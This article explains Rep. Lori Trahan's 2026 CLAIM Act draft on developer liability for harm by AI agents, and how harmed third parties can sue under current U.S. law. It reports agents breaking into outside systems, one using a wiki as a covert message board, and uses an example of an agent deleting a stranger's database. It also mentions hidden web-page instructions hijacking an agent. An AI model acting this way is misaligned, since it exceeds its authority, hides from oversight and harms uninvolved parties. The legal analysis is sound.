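# The CLAIM Act: Representative Lori Trahan's 2026 draft bill on liability for harm done by AI agents

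## The October 2026 proposal and the law it would change

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. The draft concerns AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using accounts, rather than only answering questions. Its stated aim is to hold developers, the companies that train or build these systems, accountable for the harm their agents cause. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. A third party is a person or business harmed by an AI system it neither bought nor used.

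A discussion draft is bill text that a member of Congress publishes for comment before introducing it. It has no bill number and no legal effect. Trahan had used the same procedure in June 2026 for a much larger AI bill, written with the California Republican Jay Obernolte. They released that draft to collect feedback from stakeholders, experts and the public before formally introducing the bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Drafts can change substantially at this stage. Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks reworking part of the June text, and the version they introduced in July displaced less state law than the draft had.

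As of early December 2026, the CLAIM Act is still a discussion draft. The home page of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan listed it as one in mid-November, and there have been no reports since of an introduction, a bill number or a cosponsor. That is already slower than the June draft, but the delay is weak evidence of trouble because Congress was out of session until after the November midterm elections, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when any bill it has not passed lapses. If Trahan waits for the next Congress, she would introduce the text with Democrats holding both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

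At least three unrelated proposals share the bill's short name. The Lobby News' *CLAIM Act of 2025* tracks H.R. 6674, which Representative Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico introduced in December 2025 and which went to the House Committee on Natural Resources. *Rep. Steube Introduces Birthright CLAIM Act Following Calls for Congressional Action* (Office of Rep. Greg Steube, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill on citizenship. The Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego announced the third, which deals with insurance for cannabis businesses.

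### Trahan's role and reasons

Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that she is a prominent member of the subcommittee but holds no leadership post on the committee. Her earlier technology bills dealt mostly with transparency at online platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* names two of them, the Social Media DATA Act and the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act.

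Her standing in the AI debate comes from her work with Obernolte. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) calls her a House Democratic point-person on AI regulation and on federal limits to state AI laws. It also reports that progressives in her state objected to the 269-page June draft, which would have frozen state regulation of AI development. Such displacement of state law by federal law, called preemption, also matters for the CLAIM Act because the law on compensation for injuries is mostly state law.

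The June draft became the FRONTIER Act, which deals with safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports at the largest developers. Six representatives, three from each party, signed on to it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. Trahan's office announced the CLAIM draft under her name alone. The FRONTIER Act's audits may prevent accidents, but they do not compensate a business whose records an agent has wiped. Liability, the subject of the CLAIM draft, can get that business its money back, and it gives developers that expect to pay a reason to take more care beforehand.

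The title of the October release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the draft as a way to "Hold AI Developers Accountable for Harms Caused by Their Agents". In the months before, Trahan had given broader reasons for legislating. In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* quoted her as not wanting Congress to stand aside and "give the power to set the rules to a couple of powerful private companies". On July 30, after a run of security breaches, she said that "for the second time this month, an AI model broke into real companies" (WestfordCAT, *Trahan urges Congress to approve the FRONTIER Act after AI security breaches*, 2026). By September she was describing existing federal governance of AI as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026). She made all three remarks while arguing for the bills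 with Obernolte. They explain why she wants a federal statute, but only the July remark, about damage to outside companies, relates to liability.

Two other Democratic or bipartisan proposals came out within a week of her draft. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on hacking by AI agents on October 1. On October 7, the same day as her draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, as Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Trump administration also favors liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Trahan and the administration agree that developers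 should answer for harm in court, but disagree on whether current law is good enough to make that happen. The legal experts in Eastland's article have doubts about current law, since there are few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a company has to be when it builds one.

### The tort law behind the draft

The bill would change tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money, called damages. For example, a driver who backs into a neighbor's fence has committed a tort and owes the cost of the repair, even though the two had no contract. The neighbor brings the case rather than a prosecutor, and the driver need not have committed a crime.

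To sue, a person needs a cause of action, a legal ground for bringing a claim. Loss alone is not enough. A homeowner may lose a lot of money when a new house blocks the view, but in most of the United States has no cause of action against the builder. Legislatures can create new causes of action by statute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* explains that the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal cause of action for harm from AI systems.

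The most common ground in tort is negligence, or liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a supermarket's staff leave a spill on the floor for an hour and a customer slips and breaks a wrist. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke told a Washington panel on AI agents in October that a negligence claim has four elements: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognizes, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. If the spill happened only ten seconds before the fall, the customer can't show a failure to take reasonable precautions and probably loses, however serious the injury. With an AI agent, the argument would depend on questions such as whether the developer isolated the system during training and monitored what it was doing.

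Products liability holds the makers and sellers of goods responsible for harm from defective products. When a toaster with faulty wiring sets a kitchen on fire, the owner can sue the manufacturer without relying on the shop's promises. The plaintiff must show that the item is a product and that it was badly made, badly designed or sold without adequate warnings. Software has long fit the category of "product" awkwardly.

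Under strict liability, the defendant is liable even if it took reasonable care. In California, for example, the owner of a dog that bites someone in a public park is liable even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner had no reason to expect it. Lawyers often describe products liability as strict too, although the plaintiff still has to prove that the product was defective. The *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, calls proof of a defect "a significant hurdle" for plaintiffs. The institute's model bill would remove that requirement for catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models.

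Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. If a pizzeria's driver hits a cyclist while delivering an order, the cyclist can sue the pizzeria, even if the owner hired carefully and was in the kitchen at the time. Under current law, a developer isn't liable in this way for harm done by its AI agent. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is vicariously liable only when the employee has committed a tort. Software has no legal duties to breach, so it can't commit one. A court would have to examine what the developer itself did.

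Most of these rules are state law, and judges made most of them, one case at a time. The details differ from state to state, and a ruling in Ohio does not bind a court in Texas. State legislatures sometimes change these rules. Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim.

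Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to manage AI risks consistently or fairly. Leaving the law to them also has advantages, since judges can adapt it to facts that no drafter foresaw and fifty states can try different answers. But judges can adapt the law only when a case reaches a ruling, which can take years and never happens if the parties settle. A federal liability statute could supply an answer sooner, though it would have to specify whether it replaces state rules or adds to them.

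### Why third parties are a separate problem

The best-known AI injury case so far involves a user. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on the platform Character.AI, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The court accepted that the chatbot app could count as a product, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts, and that the claims concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling helps other plaintiffs argue that software is a product, but the harm in this case came through the user's own conversations with the app.

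Suppose a logistics firm licenses an agent and tells it to clear a backlog of orders. The agent gets into the server of a supplier that has no dealings with any AI developer and deletes a database that was slowing the agent down. The logistics firm is the deployer, a business that uses another company's AI system in its own operations. The supplier is the third party. It did not choose the agent, write the agent's instructions or decide which accounts the agent could use, and it may never have heard of the developer.

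The developer and the deployer, by contrast, have a contract in which they can decide in advance who bears a loss. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one major provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A customer that dislikes the clause can bargain over the price, buy insurance, restrict the agent's permissions or go to another vendor, but the supplier had none of these options.

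The developer's terms of service do not limit what the supplier can claim, because a cap on damages or a promise to arbitrate generally binds only those who agreed to it. But without a contract, the supplier also has no promise to enforce, so it must rely on tort law or whatever statute covers the incident. It also starts with less information than a user, who at least knows which company's chatbot they were using. Hugging Face, an AI software platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI acknowledged responsibility, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

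Third parties are sometimes partly at fault. A company decides how well to protect its own servers, and a defendant will point to any weakness the company left open. But the company is then in the same position as any accident victim who might have been more careful, which is very different from having accepted the risk of somebody else's agent.

Third-party harm of this kind was hypothetical until 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board and got into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during testing, and Google said its Gemini model had hacked three companies during tests in May.

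The testing cases are simpler than the supplier's in one respect, because the developer was running its own model and there was no customer to share the blame. The remaining dispute is over how much the victim has to prove. Commercial use adds the deployer, whose instructions and permissions also shape what an agent does. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

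## What the draft says

Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm their AI agents cause even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the supplier whose database a customer's agent deleted sued for negligence, it would have to show that the developer had been careless, for instance by skipping tests that would have caught the agent deleting whatever slowed it down. A developer that had tested thoroughly could win on that point alone, but under the rule Stanciuc describes, thorough testing would not be a defense. Care would still matter under the Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking by agents, which would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

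Stanciuc gives the rule in a single sentence, and the bill's text may attach conditions to it. The sentence rules out a test based only on the developer's care, but it is consistent with at least three others:

- A court could ask whether the agent was a defective product. The supplier would then need evidence about the agent's design, such as a safer version that the developer could have built at reasonable cost. The AI LEAD Act belongs to this family: its findings, in the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, call for a federal products liability framework.
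- A court could judge the agent's conduct as if a person had done it. Someone who broke into the server and deleted the database would have committed a tort, so the supplier would win without any evidence about engineering. It would lose if the agent had merely found the logistics firm a cheaper supplier, because a human employee may do that too.
- A court could ask only whether the agent caused the harm. The supplier would win the database case easily. But unless the bill also limited which harms count, it might have a claim over the lost contract as well.

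Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees a gap in existing law because an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and nobody would be held responsible. Weil was not commenting on Trahan's draft. Judging the agent's conduct as if a person had acted would address his criticism most directly, but that is not evidence that Trahan chose this test.

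### Who could sue, and over which systems

Public descriptions of the draft all name the developer as the defendant but differ on who could sue. Wu refers to third parties, while the office's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the broader phrase "those harmed". A logistics firm whose AI agent wipes the firm's records, for example, has been harmed but is not a third party. If the bill covers only third parties, the firm would have to rely on its contract with the developer and on existing law. If it covers everyone harmed, the firm could also sue under the new rule, unless it had validly waived that right in the contract.

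The sources also differ on which systems the bill would cover. The release and Wu describe harm by agents, whereas Grande describes harm by "emerging artificial intelligence systems". An agent that transfers money out of the wrong account would fit both descriptions. A chatbot that gives a user bad medical advice is an AI system, but it only answers questions, so a bill limited to agents might not cover it. The release is the better source on this point because it comes from Trahan's own office, and its title refers specifically to agents.

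Grande also reports that people would sue for damages. This suits the supplier, which wants to recover its losses. A company whose systems an agent is still attacking would want a different remedy, a court order to stop the attack.

### Questions for the bill's text

Several other points would decide real cases, and only the bill's wording can settle them. A lawyer would check them in roughly this order:

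- Which companies count as developers? A startup might download a free model, modify it and sell an agent built on it. The victim needs to know whether to sue the startup, the company that trained the original model, or both. The Washington panel that Keith covered identified models modified by several parties as a hard case under existing law.
- Which harms count? A fire started by an agent that controls factory equipment is physical damage. A deleted database is a loss of data and business, which a statute limited to physical damage could leave out. A company that repels an attack may still spend heavily on investigating it.
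- How closely must the agent's action be linked to the harm? Panelists told Keith's audience that responsibility is harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong. A developer would want an exception for a thief who orders an agent to rob a bank account. A victim would object to one, since thieves are hard to find and often have no money.
- Which defenses remain? The supplier may have left its server without a password. The bill could ignore this, reduce the award or bar the claim.
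- What can the plaintiff recover? The cost of restoring the database is the obvious item, but lost profits may be larger. For a business that has lost $20,000, an award of lawyers' fees could determine whether suing is worthwhile at all.
- Which court hears the case? A federal claim need not be confined to federal court, and a small business may prefer the state court nearby.
- How long does the plaintiff have? An intrusion can go unnoticed for months. A deadline that runs from the break-in could expire before the victim knows about it, while one that runs from discovery would not.
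- What happens to state law? If the federal claim adds to state claims, the supplier can bring both. If it replaces them, a plaintiff in a state with more generous rules could end up worse off.
- Can a contract shift the loss? The developer's terms do not bind the supplier. But after paying the supplier, the developer might use a clause like the one Dickinson Wright describes to demand the money back from the logistics firm. A ban on waivers by victims would not necessarily prevent this, because the logistics firm is not the victim.

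## How an injured third party sues an AI developer today

For now, a third party has to rely on state tort law and a federal hacking statute. If a logistics firm's agent deleted a supplier's database, the supplier would have to identify the developer, choose a legal ground and prove every part of the claim. Many cases end early, when the judge rules on a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. Most AI rulings so far are of this kind, so they show only what a plaintiff may try to prove.

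### Finding the developer

The supplier starts with its own server logs, which may record when the intrusion happened, which internet addresses it came from and which account the agent used. The addresses often lead to a cloud provider, which is unlikely to name its customer without a subpoena. If the supplier doesn't know whom to sue, it can file against an unnamed "Doe" defendant and ask the court for permission to send subpoenas. It has to pay for this before it knows whether anyone is worth suing.

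The cloud customer may be the logistics firm. It knows which agent it licensed, but it may not want to help, since it could be a defendant too. The firm or the developer may hold the record of the agent's instructions and actions, and either might delete it in the ordinary course of business. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's survey *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026) suggests that companies investigating AI-assisted theft of trade secrets may need to demand that the AI platform preserve its records, or even seek an emergency court order. The same advice applies to the supplier, which should also ask the developer to keep the exact version of the model, since a newer one may soon replace it.

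Government pressure may lead developers to reveal some incidents. Eastland reports that on October 9, 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. But the statement gives victims no right to see the developer's records.

Sometimes one company sells the agent and another trained the model inside it. Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, shows how a plaintiff can bring claims against the second company. The judge let the claims against Google go ahead partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the chatbot, Character.AI, which Character Technologies runs. That theory relied on the allegation that Google had contributed its own technology and helped build it into the product. Evidence that Character Technologies had used technology similar to Google's would not have been enough. A supplier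 suing the maker of the underlying model would need similar facts about how closely the two companies worked together.

### Choosing a ground

Plaintiffs usually plead several grounds at once. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator, sued xAI in New York in January 2026, alleging that its chatbot Grok had made sexually explicit images of her at other people's request. Her claims include strict liability for defective design, defective manufacture and inadequate warnings, along with negligence, public nuisance, deceptive business practices and violation of privacy rights (Stone, 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*). She sued only xAI, not the users who typed the requests.

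The supplier's main state-law grounds for suing are negligence and products liability. It would also consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law that is mainly a criminal law against hacking but allows some victims to sue for damages or for a court order to stop the intrusion.

Most business victims qualify to sue by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The Act counts the cost of investigating the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. A few days of work by an outside security firm could be enough. Victims can also qualify if, for instance, the violation caused physical injury or threatened public safety.

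The mental-state requirement is much harder to meet. The most serious provision on damage covers someone who intentionally causes damage by knowingly sending code or a command. Two others cover damage caused recklessly or without any particular fault, but only if the person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. In the supplier's case, the logistics firm wanted its backlog cleared, and the developer had never heard of the supplier. An agent may have planned the break-in step by step, but it is not a legal person, so a court cannot simply assign its intention to a company.

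The claim is stronger if somebody ordered the break-in, or if the developer kept the agent running after it learned what was happening. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held a company liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because it kept accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in a letter to stop. The victim of a continuing intrusion therefore has reason to write to the developer and the deployer at once.

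The Act also doesn't allow civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a supplier that says the developer built the agent carelessly has to sue under state law instead. A supplier that does have a claim under the Act must sue within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage.

### A duty to a stranger

In a negligence claim, the supplier must show that the developer owed it a duty of care even though the two had no dealings. The Garcia ruling helps because the Florida test it applied does not require the victim to be a customer. Under that test, a duty arises when someone's activity creates a foreseeable risk of harming others and that person can control the risk. The judge found that Garcia had alleged enough, since the company had released the chatbot to the public while allegedly knowing its dangers. Other states may apply a narrower test, especially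 when the victim has lost only money.

A developer will reply that it has no duty to control what other people do with its product. Plaintiffs do better when they focus on the company's own conduct. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money to stock scams advertised on Facebook sued Meta, whose AI tools had allegedly generated some of the ads' text and images. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge allowed the negligence claim to proceed. Because the investors alleged that Meta did more than fail to act, they did not need to show a special relationship with it. The supplier would likewise stress that the developer trained the agent to work around obstacles and sold it with the tools to do so.

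The estate of Suzanne Adams has a harder case. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, and a parallel federal suit alleges that the chatbot supported his belief that she was spying on him. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the state court has consolidated the estate's case with a dozen others against OpenAI. California has required therapists to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976. The estate could argue that a chatbot company has a comparable duty when a user's conversations point to a particular person. OpenAI could answer that it is not a therapist and that no employee was following the conversations.

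An injured third party can use the growing evidence from developers' own safety tests and incident reports to show that the harm was foreseeable. After the intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed in 2026, a developer will find it harder to argue that nobody could expect an agent to enter an outside company's systems.

In products liability, the supplier can largely skip this step. Florida's highest court extended strict products liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, noting that every other state to face the question had done the same.

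### Breach or defect

To prove negligence, the supplier has to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. It might point to a test the developer skipped, an alarm nobody answered or a permission the agent didn't need. The developer holds most of the evidence, and the supplier normally gets it only through discovery, when each side must hand over documents. If the complaint is too vague, the court may grant a motion to dismiss before discovery begins.

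*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how a careful developer can win. ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit that did not exist. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the journalist had reason to know that the answer was invented. Quinn Emanuel's survey notes that the court also refused to treat releasing a system that can invent facts as negligent in itself. The court counted OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors as evidence of reasonable care. A developer that tests and monitors its agents would make the same argument. But a state trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and following industry practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios even though few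 tugs had them.

A plaintiff may avoid much of this debate if the developer broke a statute written to prevent the harm. The Garcia judge allowed a claim of this kind, based on a Florida law that protects minors from sexual conduct online. New statutes may allow more such claims. Minnesota banned apps that make sexualized images of people without their consent, starting in August 2026, and xAI failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The supplier has no obvious statute of this kind to rely on, because the hacking statute requires intent.

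To prove a defect, the supplier might argue that a safer agent would have asked for confirmation before deleting anything, or refused to use a password it had found by accident. An expert would have to show that the change was practical. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the burden can shift to the manufacturer to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. This helps an outsider who can't inspect the model.

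A single bad result does not prove that an agent's design is defective. An agent that deletes the wrong data once in a million tasks may be more reliable than the people it replaced. UIC Law Library describes a debate over whether to define a defect by average performance, inherent risk or the user's degree of control. It also notes that even a model's developers may be unable to explain its decisions, and that a system may change after release.

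Later safety fixes have limited value as evidence. xAI restricted Grok's image feature in January 2026, after the images had spread. Federal evidence rules generally forbid a plaintiff from using a fix made after the injury, such as this one, to prove that the earlier design was defective. The plaintiff can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

A claim based on missing warnings is awkward for an outsider like the supplier, which would never have seen a warning in the agent's manual. The supplier would have to show that the logistics firm would have read the warning and restricted the agent, which requires evidence from a company that may itself be a defendant. As Stanciuc describes it, Trahan's draft would not require proof of carelessness, though it might still require proof of a defect.

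### Causation when a user's instruction came in between

The supplier must show that the developer's carelessness, or the defect, caused the deletion. Suppose the alleged defect is a missing confirmation step. If the logistics firm's employees approved every request without reading it, the step would have made no difference and the claim would fail.

The supplier could ask an expert to run the same version of the agent many times on a copy of the task, with and without the proposed safeguard. One run would prove little, because agents do not act identically each time. If the agent deleted the database in 30 of 100 runs without the safeguard and in none with it, that would be strong evidence that the safeguard prevents the deletion. The supplier may need a court order to access the right version.

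Courts then ask whether the user's conduct should relieve the developer of responsibility. An ordinary instruction, such as to clear a backlog, probably won't, because the developer sold the agent to follow such instructions. If the user told the agent to remove anything that slows the work down, the developer has a better argument that the user should share the blame. If the user deliberately directed the agent to attack the supplier, the developer will argue that the user's wrongdoing is the real cause of the harm. That argument often works, but it is weaker when the developer should have guarded against that kind of misuse.

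The chain of causation in St. Clair's case is short, because users asked for the images, Grok allegedly made them, and the images were the harm. The chain in the Adams case is longer, because a person's decision to kill came between the chatbot's answers and the death. The estate has to prove that the conversations influenced that decision and that OpenAI should have foreseen such a result.

A related ruling suggests that courts will examine these links separately for each victim. Soelberg's estate is separately suing OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI argued that this suit should not proceed alongside the Adams case, but Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed on April 13, 2026. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The ruling concerned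 only whether both cases could continue.

Even a plaintiff who proves causation may recover only part of the loss. A jury can assign shares of fault to the developer, the deployer, a malicious user and the victim. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, so if the jury puts 60 percent of the fault on a user who has disappeared, the plaintiff may be unable to collect that share.

### A loss that the court will compensate

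Tort law protects people and property better than it protects income. Under the economic loss rule, a plaintiff usually cannot recover in negligence for a financial loss unless it follows from injury to the plaintiff or damage to the plaintiff's property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, nearby businesses lost customers as thousands of residents moved out. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover this lost income in negligence. The judges worried about where liability would end, because almost everyone who trades with a stricken area loses something.

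A developer could use the same argument after an agent shuts down a payment network. Thousands of shops might lose a day's sales even though the agent never touched their computers. The network's owner would have a better claim than the shops would.

The supplier's claim is somewhere in between. If an agent set fire to its warehouse, the property damage would be clear, and the award could include profits lost because of the fire. Courts disagree on whether data counts as property for this purpose, so the supplier should document any damage to the server itself and the cost of rebuilding the files, not only the orders it lost. Its negligence claim would be even weaker if the agent copied the database without changing it.

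The rule varies from state to state. Florida's highest court confined it to products liability in 2013, so an ordinary negligence claim for financial loss has a better chance there. Some other claims avoid the rule. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expressly covers the cost of responding to an intrusion, if the plaintiff can prove the required intent. Defamation law also compensates financial harm, including harm to a business. Quinn Emanuel's survey describes a solar company that sued Google over a false statement in an AI summary that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company.

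Claims for emotional harm face their own limits. Besides her claims over her son's death, Garcia sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress on herself. The judge dismissed this claim because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, was directed at her son, and did not take place in her presence. St. Clair has a stronger position on the last two points because the images depicted her.

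### Whether software is a product

A developer sued for products liability may argue that its agent is a service or a collection of information, not a product. The judge in Garcia distinguished between an app's design and its ideas. Under that distinction, missing age checks and characters programmed with human mannerisms could support a products liability claim, but the content of a conversation alone could not.

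This is the most important U.S. ruling on the question so far, but it has limited force. A single trial judge issued it, applying Florida law. Garcia then agreed to settle with Google and Character.AI, and the court dismissed the case in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

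An earlier Florida case is closer to the supplier's situation. A man hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, arguing that its app had distracted the driver. In 2022 a state trial court accepted that the app was a product. His claim was about how the app worked, not any idea it expressed. A company whose database an agent deleted would also be suing over how software worked, so the Garcia judge's distinction helps that company more than it helps someone harmed by a chatbot's words.

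The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market from December 2026.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor generally can't sue Facebook for it. It is less clear whether this protection covers material that a company's own AI produces.

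Judge Seeborg's two rulings on the same day in March 2026 show where Section 230's protection may end. In *Bouck*, he refused to apply the statute because Meta's AI tools had allegedly written some of the false statements. He dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, also about stock scams, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread ads written by the scammers. Goldman suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that the statute does not cover new material from a generative model.

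The Bouck investors still lost. In June the judge held that if Meta had helped make the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the investors from bringing it under state law. Attributing the statements to Meta had avoided one defense but exposed the investors to another. A plaintiff should therefore check how its theory of who created the harmful material affects the rest of its claim.

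Many chatbot cases have not depended on Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that plaintiffs have done better by attacking a system's design and safety features than by treating the company as a publisher. Three Tennessee teenagers are now suing xAI over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photos. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies Section 230 as a possible issue in that case.

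Deleting a database is even further from publishing. A developer might try the defense if hidden instructions on a stranger's web page took control of the agent, since those instructions would be information from someone else. But the supplier would be suing over the agent's actions and the developer's failure to protect the agent from such instructions.

In Garcia's case, the defendants raised a free-speech defense, arguing that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive what the chatbot writes. The judge agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. The case settled before the question was resolved.

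A free-speech defense is a more serious obstacle to a suit over false statements than to one over erased files, because defamation law already includes protections for speech and commands that erase files are much harder to present as speech. A public figure, for example, must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. This standard is hard to apply when no employee saw the statement before the user did. Defamation suits can still get past the first stage. In July 2026 Google failed to escape a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

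### The plea that the AI acted on its own

A defendant may also argue that the AI system made its own decision, so no company is to blame. Air Canada made a version of this argument after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. It described the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024. Judge Seeborg was also not persuaded when Meta said that software, not people, had reviewed the scam ads. He reasoned that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim ignorance.

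California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since January 1, 2026, bans this defense. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the ban covers the whole supply chain, from the company that trained the model to the business using it. The supplier could therefore sue both the developer and the logistics firm, and neither could blame the agent's independence, though they could still blame each other.

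AB 316 does not create strict liability. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer could not argue that the agent chose to delete the database, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen an agent breaking into a stranger's server to clear a backlog of orders. The two arguments can rely on much the same evidence, so the statute's practical effect depends partly on how carefully judges separate them. According to the analysis on Mondaq, the banned defense was legally doubtful anyway, which suggests that AB 316 more often spares plaintiffs from having to rebut it than changes the outcome of a case.

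A plaintiff outside California can't assume California's statute applies. If the supplier is in Ohio and the developer is in San Francisco, the court must first decide which state's law governs. Texas has its own AI statute, which took effect the same day and focuses on intentional misconduct.

### Where a third party is worse placed than a user

A third party has one advantage over a user: it has not accepted the developer's terms. But people who did not ask for the harmful output may be customers in some other way. xAI argued that St. Clair had agreed to bring any dispute in Texas, and it sued her there for $75,000 (Delouya, *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, 2026). In July 2026 a New York judge refused to pause the transfer of her own suit to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). On October 20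 a Texas judge declined to dismiss xAI's suit against her (Clough, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, 2026). These rulings concern where and under what terms she may sue, not whether xAI is liable for the images.

Other plaintiffs have fared better. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four people over Grok images. Three use X, the social network that runs Grok, and xAI said they had accepted its clause sending disputes to Texas courts by clicking "Got it" on a notice. The fourth, who is not alleged to be an X user, says her father used Grok to alter images of her as a minor. *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the judge declined in September to pause the case or move it to Texas. Before filing, a business therefore has reason to check whether the terms of any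 account it holds with the developer include a clause on courts or arbitration.

At most other steps, the outsider has the harder task:

- **Evidence.** A user often has the conversation or task history. The supplier may have only traces on its server, and needs a court's help to get the rest.
- **Duty.** A user can point to a relationship with the company. The supplier has to show that the developer should have foreseen harm to strangers like it.
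- **Warnings and promises.** Garcia could allege that a proper warning would have led her to stop her son from using the app. She could also claim under Florida's consumer law that he had believed the characters were real people. The supplier saw no warning and relied on no advertisement.
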